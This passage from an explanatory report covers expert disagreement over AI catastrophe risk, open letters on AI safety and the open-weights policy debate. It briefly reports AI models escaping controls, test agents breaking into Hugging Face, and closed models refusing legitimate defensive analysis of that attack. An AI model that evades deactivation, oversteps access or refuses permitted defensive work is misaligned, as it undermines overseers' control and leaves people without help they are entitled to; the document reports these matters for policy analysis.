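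The participants and organisers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 33 that would have an answer by 2030, most of them after only ten minutes' thought. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether leading models would be found able, by the end of 2030, to work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body. This question was expected to remove more disagreement than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

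Yet it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues show why with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. At that probability, the expected gap between the two is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a narrowing of one point. The researchers' own logarithmic measure gives 5.35%, which they translate into 1.22 points. On either measure, the pair would converge mainly because Yael would worry less if nothing alarming turned up, since a positive finding would widen the gap.

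A low starting estimate also limits how much someone can expect it to change. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. What happens in the 70 years after 2030 matters too, and the groups might have missed a better question. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how several surprises together would change people's minds, so the 5% applies to one question and doesn't limit how much all the evidence available by 2030 could change them.

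Participants disagreed about what some outcomes would imply. Ten said that world economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. Such growth might show that AI was dangerously powerful, or that people could control it. Participants also disagreed about whether the US government would require testing before release by 2030. The median concerned participant thought this 80% likely and the median sceptic 10%, but neither would have changed their estimate of catastrophe on learning the answer.

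Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely events. The concerned group thought the same of survival, and compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, who wiped out many large animals. Each group would have been swayed most by people like themselves changing their minds. If leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the concerned group would have changed theirs a great deal and the median sceptic not at all.

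Fast progress in AI hasn't resolved the disagreement. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result counts against the forecasters who expected slow progress, but the sceptics of 2023 already expected very powerful AI this century. They doubted that it would have the goal of killing everyone, or the ability to do so.

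The project was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed. It included no distinct group of accelerationists or ethics researchers, and most of the sceptics weren't AI researchers. Some forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants were asked to imagine AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the later risk of existential catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

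Researchers in other fields can also fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Same costs, opposite verdicts

Two people can disagree about a safety rule solely because they assign different probabilities to an AI catastrophe. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that a testing rule would cost $20 billion, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and that the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. The rule's expected benefit is the probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × $10 trillion.

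The rule breaks even if the probability is 2%. Anna puts the probability at 10%, so she expects a benefit of $100 billion and supports the rule. Ben puts it at 0.1%, so he expects a benefit of $1 billion and opposes the rule.

If the damage were a hundred times greater, as it might be with extinction, Ben's expected benefit would also reach $100 billion and he would support the rule too. Several sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project reasoned this way, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". An opponent who accepts such high stakes therefore has to argue that the rule wouldn't work. If Ben thinks it would cut the probability by a thousandth rather than a tenth, his expected benefit falls back to $1 billion.

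When an official can't tell which of them is right, Bengio recommends averaging the disputed probabilities, for instance with a poll of experts. Averaging favours whoever is more worried. In the original example, an official who gives Anna only a one-in-five chance of being right gets an average of 2.08%, which is barely enough to justify the rule.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to using a single number to express ignorance. Suppose one face of a die is known to have a star and three others might have one. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker may need both figures. For Anna and Ben, the range would be 0.1% to 10%. The break-even point lies inside that range, so the calculation does not settle the question, and the official has to decide who bears the burden of proof.

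### Whose interests do the arguments serve?

Because the arguments are hard to settle, each side also attacks the other's motives. Accelerationists and defenders of open models say that safety warnings serve regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Andreessen borrows an analogy from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen casts sincere safety researchers as the Baptists and executives who want protection from start-ups as the bootleggers.

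There is some evidence for the charge that calls for regulation are meant to keep out smaller competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models, and large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones. Critics made similar accusations in September 2026, when heads of AI companies called for slower development. But companies that praise regulation in general often oppose particular bills, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. A high compute threshold also exempts most start-ups, so it would do little to keep them out. The charge is also hard to apply to Bengio, who is a university professor, or to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

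The opposite charge is that opponents of regulation speak for their investors or employers. Bengio, for example, writes of powerful lobbies against regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, and Yann LeCun worked for Meta while he argued against safety bills. LeCun has kept his views since leaving Meta, which suggests they weren't just his employer's, but he now has his own AI company. People also tend to choose employers they agree with, so a match between someone's job and opinions doesn't show which came first.

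Neither charge shows that an argument is wrong. The sceptic Maciej Cegłowski had argued partly from how people who worry about AI look to outsiders. MIRI replied that once people have heard an argument, they needn't put much weight on who made it. This works for premises that outsiders can check, such as whether a rule exempts small firms. It works less well for a probability of catastrophe given without supporting reasoning, or for a company's account of unpublished tests, because the listener has to rely on the speaker's judgement and honesty. In those cases, a speaker's financial interest is a good reason to seek a second opinion.

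## How did open letters sort researchers into camps?

Between March 2023 and March 2026, AI researchers signed five prominent public statements, and outsiders could see from the lists of signatories who was on which side. The lists are only a rough guide to what researchers believe, because some signed the same text for different reasons and others rejected a text despite agreeing with several of its recommendations. The statements changed public debate more than law.

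An open letter has one fixed wording, so researchers with many qualified opinions about AI must either sign it or not, and the organisers publish the names of those who do. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says one aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take severe risks seriously. Experts who worry in private then learn that their colleagues worry too, and that everyone else knows it, which makes speaking up easier. People who dislike the text have a reason to publish a reply, partly because silence can look like consent. Reporters then have two lists of names, which make a simpler story than a range of opinions. Researchers later used open letters in narrower disputes, including SB 1047, open weights and a 2026 call for slower development.

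### Three statements in 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the demand was narrow, since other AI research and products already on the market could continue. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train the model, so competitors didn't know how much they could use without exceeding it.

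The signatories included Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley. The Decoder also lists three researchers from DeepMind and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, so people who feared the technology's power signed alongside at least one known for doubting it. The Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and that the institute then began to verify names.

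The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Gebru wrote with Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and which was at the centre of her dispute with Google. On 31 March the four published a reply through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media. They also agreed that unelected technology executives shouldn't decide society's future, but they didn't want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to decide it either. Their main objection, already familiar from the ethics camp, was that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that diverted attention from exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

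The four neither endorsed nor opposed the six-month pause. Both groups of AI experts favoured regulation, but Reuters reported in its headline that experts had disowned the campaign. Critics could also point to the institute's funding as a motive, since the Musk Foundation had been its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach on 30 May 2023 with a statement of only 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept the text short so that as many people as possible could accept it, according to a news report on techyes. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads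 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, notes that no Meta executives signed.

This time most replies came from commentators. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and other newspapers suspected regulatory capture. Signatories were also free to disagree about the word "extinction". The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the text, then wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had meant that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a problem worth taking seriously.

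The open-model camp signed its own letter at the end of October 2023, just before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* rejects the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" of AI models can protect society. The signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power. They asked for investment in openness but did not propose a law.

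The 1,821 signatories included LeCun, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng and the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer of open models. Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and other researchers known for work on present harms signed too, as did an investor from Andreessen's firm. The ethics camp had opposed the safety camp in March. Now several of its members sided with companies whose products they might otherwise have criticised, because both distrusted a few closed laboratories. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. Two of them, Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, had also signed the May statement on extinction.

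### Superintelligence and the Pro-Human Declaration

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably. A later edition of the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

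AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. The number later passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is an ally of the campaign, but the signatories' political range supports its claim.

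Signatories described their demand differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, in the same press release, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) also called it a ban. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. His objection was reasonable for the first condition, because scientists would struggle to agree that a system was safe without building something close to it, and the text leaves unclear how much of that work the prohibition would allow. No rival list of names comparable to Mozilla's seems to have followed.

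The institute's next project, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much longer. It came out of a January 2026 meeting at a New Orleans hotel of about 90 people from unions, churches, campaign groups and conservative media. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* says that they didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, and that the organisers kept the AI industry out. The declaration was published on 4 March. Its 33 principles, grouped under five headings, include an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, protection of children from manipulative chatbots, liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

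The Declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Bengio, Bannon and Meredith Whittaker all signed. Whittaker had dismissed the risk of extinction as a ghost story, but one of the principles she endorsed would prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House describe the institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and help China. They criticise the whole campaign and don't address the 33 principles individually.

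### Does a vague text unite more people?

| Statement | What it asks for | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs stop training models above GPT-4 for six months, or governments step in | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk as a priority | Over 350 at launch |
| Safety and openness, October 2023 | Investment in openness, and caution about regulation | 1,821 |
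| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Over 700 at launch, later over 50,000 |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles for AI companies and governments | 908 people and 313 organisations |

In the table, the pause letter has about ninety times as many signatures as the much vaguer extinction statement had at launch, although organisers often assume that vague wording attracts more support. But the organisers of the two recruited signatories differently. Members of the public could sign the pause letter, while the extinction statement concentrated on well-known people, whose signatures the Center for AI Safety confirmed by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

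A better test is whether a statement unites people whose interests conflict. By that measure the extinction statement did best in 2023. The leaders of three competing AI companies signed it, as did academics who wanted to regulate them. One commenter on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, who had also signed the pause letter, thought that such a simple message made it easier to build a broad coalition. The three leaders hadn't signed the pause letter, whose proposal would have stopped their work for six months. They didn't sign the 2025 superintelligence statement either, though conservatives, clergy and celebrities did. Specific wording therefore seems to deter mainly the people who would have to comply, and it may lose little support among everyone else.

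The Pro-Human Declaration is the main exception. It is the most detailed of the five and has some of the broadest political support. It drew that support partly because most of its signatories run unions, churches or campaign groups and would bear none of the costs. (Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, is an exception.) A long list of provisions also gives each group something it cares about. A teachers' union that signs to protect children, for example, may not mind a clause on self-replicating software.

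Signing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) commits people to less than its length suggests, since it records only that signatories agree with the spirit of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, would not agree even to that without adding a statement of its own. It added eight policy demands, most of them about workers, and warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

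The Declaration's campaign follows the usual pattern on a larger scale. Scripps News reports that more than a million people have signed it. But the public petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, asks people to support only the five headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge", and links to the full text. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people support human control of AI, but weak evidence that they support imprisoning executives.

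Vague statements also require less of policymakers. A minister can agree that preventing extinction is a global priority without passing a law or spending money. The pause letter, in contrast, called for a six-month pause, so its failure was clear by October 2023. Even the Declaration leaves the hardest legal choices open. It doesn't define a "powerful" AI system, set a compute threshold, or name an agency with the authority to stop a project.

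### What policy followed

The AI companies did not pause in 2023, and Musk founded his own, xAI, within months of signing the pause letter. European politicians paid more attention to it. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded with a letter of their own. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared its main concern, and asked for a world summit on AI. The pause letter did not prompt the Act itself, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

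Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union address in September 2023, less than four months after it appeared, when she proposed an international panel of experts on AI. The statement could not have prompted Sam Altman's testimony to Congress, which DailyAI places in the same month, because he testified on 16 May, two weeks before it appeared. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced his AI safety summit eight days after the statement. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and in April his government had announced the taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. The statement may have helped him justify the summit, but the only evidence of a link is the timing.

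Much the same is true of Mozilla's statement. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, submitted evidence on privacy and liability to a Senate forum on 8 November 2023, about a week after the statement (Surman, 2023, in *AI Insight Forum*). The Senate had begun that series of forums in September. The coalition's later work is easier to trace. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open models, and Mozilla (2024) describes a joint letter to that consultation urging great caution about regulating their publication. Biden had ordered the consultation before Mozilla published its statement, but the statement brought allies together in time to influence its outcome.

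In the United States, the clearest documentary link between an open letter and a bill appeared three years after the letter. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes the 2023 pause letter, including its request for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Sanders used the letter to support a different measure, since the signatories had wanted to halt the training of certain models and the bill would halt the building of data centres. The announcement calls the signatories more than 1,000 "industry leaders and scientists", while an opinion article from the same office, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, calls them "AI experts, including Elon Musk". Political summaries like these can easily make a letter with a mixed list of signatories look like a scientific verdict.

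The Pro-Human Declaration repeats the superintelligence statement's wording almost exactly, but it requires consensus that superintelligence "can be" built safely, where the statement had "will be". It is less clear whether the statement influenced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill goes further than the statement because its ban would be permanent, with no condition for lifting it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also uses a wider definition, which includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

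Sanders' office also justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The open letters had made the idea of a superintelligence ban familiar, but there is no evidence that they supplied the bill's text. Support was mixed once the demand carried penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports endorsements from experts and a number of employees at AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but gives the bill little chance in Congress.

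The Declaration's most visible result was the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) says the event was meant to push Congress to act faster. Days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China win. The two main speakers agreed on the danger but not on who should act. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted executive action and an end to the supply of American chips to China.

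## Why do open weights divide researchers so sharply?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model. Researchers who fear misuse object to this, while those who fear the concentration of power in a few companies welcome it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) traces both the benefits of open models and the difficulty of managing their risks to the lack of central control. Bengio, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face are among its 22 authors, so people from opposing camps can agree on the effects of publishing weights. The camps disagree about whether the law should ever prevent it, and about how much evidence of danger that would require.

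### Rules written for closed models

The developer of a closed model runs it on servers it controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can therefore see how people use the model, block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI learned that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and it restored an earlier version. It could not do the same for copies people have downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open model it published that August, which is now downloaded more than three million times a month. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

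Several of the tools in a typical safety law assume the first kind of developer.

| What the law requires | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Switches off access | Can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep running |
| Watch for misuse | Checks its own records of use | Sees only what happens on its own service |
| Pay for harm done by modified versions | Decides who may modify the model, and how | May owe money for changes that strangers made |
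| Certify that safeguards work | Tests the product that customers use | Can test only the version it publishes |

A law that requires a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model amounts to a ban on publishing weights. So does a law that requires certification of every modified version, because the developer never sees most of them. A developer that publishes weights can still comply with a liability law by paying damages, but it can't limit how much it might owe.

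Legislators can soften each rule by applying the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controls, holding whoever modified the model liable, and certifying only the published version. A developer that releases open weights can then comply, but the copies most likely to cause harm fall outside the rules. The person who modified a model may be anonymous, penniless or abroad. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who caused a given harm. In 2024, California legislators had to decide whether to soften such rules in SB 1047.

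Developers could still arrange some monitoring of open models with the companies that host them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that many people run open models through specialised hosting companies, which know what models their customers use. This monitoring would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

### The case for openness

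Researchers who favour open weights argue most often that they allow outside scrutiny. With the weights, an auditor or journalist can examine a model without the company's permission. Academics also need models that stay the same, but companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them. The filters on closed models can also block legitimate work, such as simulating abusive online behaviour to study it. Open weights help the safety camp too. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier.

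Openness also spreads economic power. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. A start-up could download the models for free. Users can also change how an open model behaves, whereas only the developer of a closed model decides what it will and won't do. But Kapoor and colleagues add that weights without the training data are not enough to study how a model acquired its biases, and that open models do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

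The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the writer Kevin Xu defended open models to a general audience in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026). They credit open-source software with supporting education, innovation and competition for decades, and argue that AI doesn't change this. They call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and open models the only counterweight. They also think openness makes models safer, because more engineers can find and fix faults.

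The analogy that supporters of open weights draw with open-source software works well for competition, where Linux did weaken Microsoft's hold on the market, but less well for safety. An engineer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Fixes are also less effective for models, because someone who wants a dangerous model has good reason to keep the old version, while software users have good reason to install a repaired one.

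The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for openness. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, so keeping weights closed had not prevented the incident. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models then refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the material looked dangerous. The company instead used an open model that it could run itself. Developers of closed models could partly solve this problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access, but the defenders would still depend on the developers' decisions.

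The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the greater risk at present is the loss of innovation and liberty if the government favours closed models.

### The case for limits

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. No authority can withdraw these models, though police can prosecute the people who make the images.

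Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more concerned about biology. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers. He does not claim to have shown this, and thinks testing should decide it.

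No such disaster has happened, but that is weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as proof, because the danger depends on abilities that are still emerging. It also argues for separating advanced open models from the rest, since even the ten most downloaded open models differ greatly in ability. Most advocates of limits want a similar distinction. Amodei, for example, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

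Because publication is irreversible, companies should delay it in doubtful cases. But delay also has drawbacks, and it achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable model the following month.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the additional danger that an open model creates beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. If a model only repeats what is in a public encyclopaedia, withholding it protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a method with six steps:

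1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) applied a framework for assessing the added risk from open models to seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, but it did not conclude that they were wrong. The framework also explained some of the disagreement among researchers, because the studies had covered different steps of it and made different assumptions.

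The results depended on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. They found a considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models let people with no special skill produce images of a specific person, and some ran on an ordinary phone.

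Kapoor and colleagues stated openly that the finding on security flaws assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026, AI agents could exploit a previously unknown flaw and break into a real company's systems. An assessment from 2024 can't show that a much more capable open model would add little risk today.

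OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with open models, and went ahead.

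A series of such decisions can add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose regulators allow any release that raises a risk by less than 10% compared with what is already available, and each new model raises it by 5%. Every release would pass, but after ten releases the risk would be about 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). No single comparison would show this increase, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an intergovernmental review that Bengio chaired, also warns that small increases can accumulate. Regulators could avoid the problem by comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date, but they would then sometimes block a model that added almost nothing to what was already public.

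When a closed model is the baseline, comparing test scores can understate the risk an open model adds. Both models may have the same dangerous ability, but the closed model's developer can use filters and monitoring to keep most people from using it. The difference in risk shrinks if people can easily get round those safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

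*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, but notes that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm the model will do later. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves out loss of control, the safety camp's central fear, so it was unlikely to end the dispute between the safety and open-model camps.

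### How far behind are open models?

Both sides care about how far open models trail closed ones, because marginal risk depends on what closed models can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the research institute Epoch AI has put the lag at six months to a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a similar figure. The gap seems narrower in computer security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the best Chinese open models trail the best closed models on security tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

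These figures cover only released models. Closed developers also have unreleased ones, so open models are probably further behind the best existing system. A single average can also hide large differences between tasks. Still, the estimates suggest a gap of months rather than years, and the one that covers two periods shows it shrinking.

Both camps can use this result. Defenders of openness can say that an open model six months behind adds little to what customers of closed models already have. Advocates of limits can reply that any dangerous ability in a closed model will probably be available without safeguards half a year later. Governments can use the lag as a warning by testing the most capable closed models to learn what open models will soon be able to do. But most legislatures need more than six months to pass a law, so the warning helps only if an agency already has the power to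 act on it.

### How the EU drew the line

The European Union exempted open models from some duties and then removed the exemption for the most capable ones. In its June 2023 position on the AI Act, the European Parliament called for binding duties on the developers of all foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In November, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and that the law regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

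France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Mistral, a months-old Paris start-up, made open models, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The German company Aleph Alpha also lobbied against strict rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products instead of the underlying technology. Only weeks earlier, he had signed Mozilla's letter on openness. Many researchers argued for openness on principle, but the argument was also useful to his company.

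The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open models need not prepare the technical documentation that closed developers keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. But this exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights.

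Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25, so openness alone would not exempt such a model from the systemic-risk duties. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in some American laws.

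Most of the Act's duties concern what a developer does before release, so it avoids some of the problems that open developers have with shutdown and liability rules. But even good cybersecurity, for instance, can't keep anyone from obtaining weights that the developer has already published. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines shift responsibility for a modified model to whoever makes a large change, roughly one that uses more than a third of the original training compute, though someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less.

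Binding rules remained, but the three governments helped confine the heaviest ones to a few models. Their motives were largely industrial. Days after the agreement, President Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it might never produce. In February 2024, shortly before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its strongest model without open weights. France and Germany could cite the researchers' arguments as a respectable reason for their position, but they probably would have defended their companies anyway.

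### From the NTIA report to the White House exemption

The United States decided to wait for evidence. President Biden's October 2023 order led to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence of risk, building the capacity to respond quickly, and keeping open the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

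The report largely adopted the logic of marginal risk and had the same weakness. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released models with the dangerous abilities. A restriction would then come too late for any of those models that were open. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the policy of not restricting American open models continued under him.

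In August 2026 the Trump administration planned to leave open models out of its voluntary safety review of new frontier models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, relying on unnamed people quoted in American media, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might still face review later if their abilities suddenly improved.

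The exemption makes sense if open models always trail closed ones, because the government will already have tested closed models with similar abilities. Yet testing before release matters most for open models, because a company can still fix a closed model if officials find a problem a month after launch.

### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became much louder when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Officials in Washington were debating how to respond to Chinese open models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes growing speculation that the administration might restrict open models to address security risks and slow the spread of Chinese ones.

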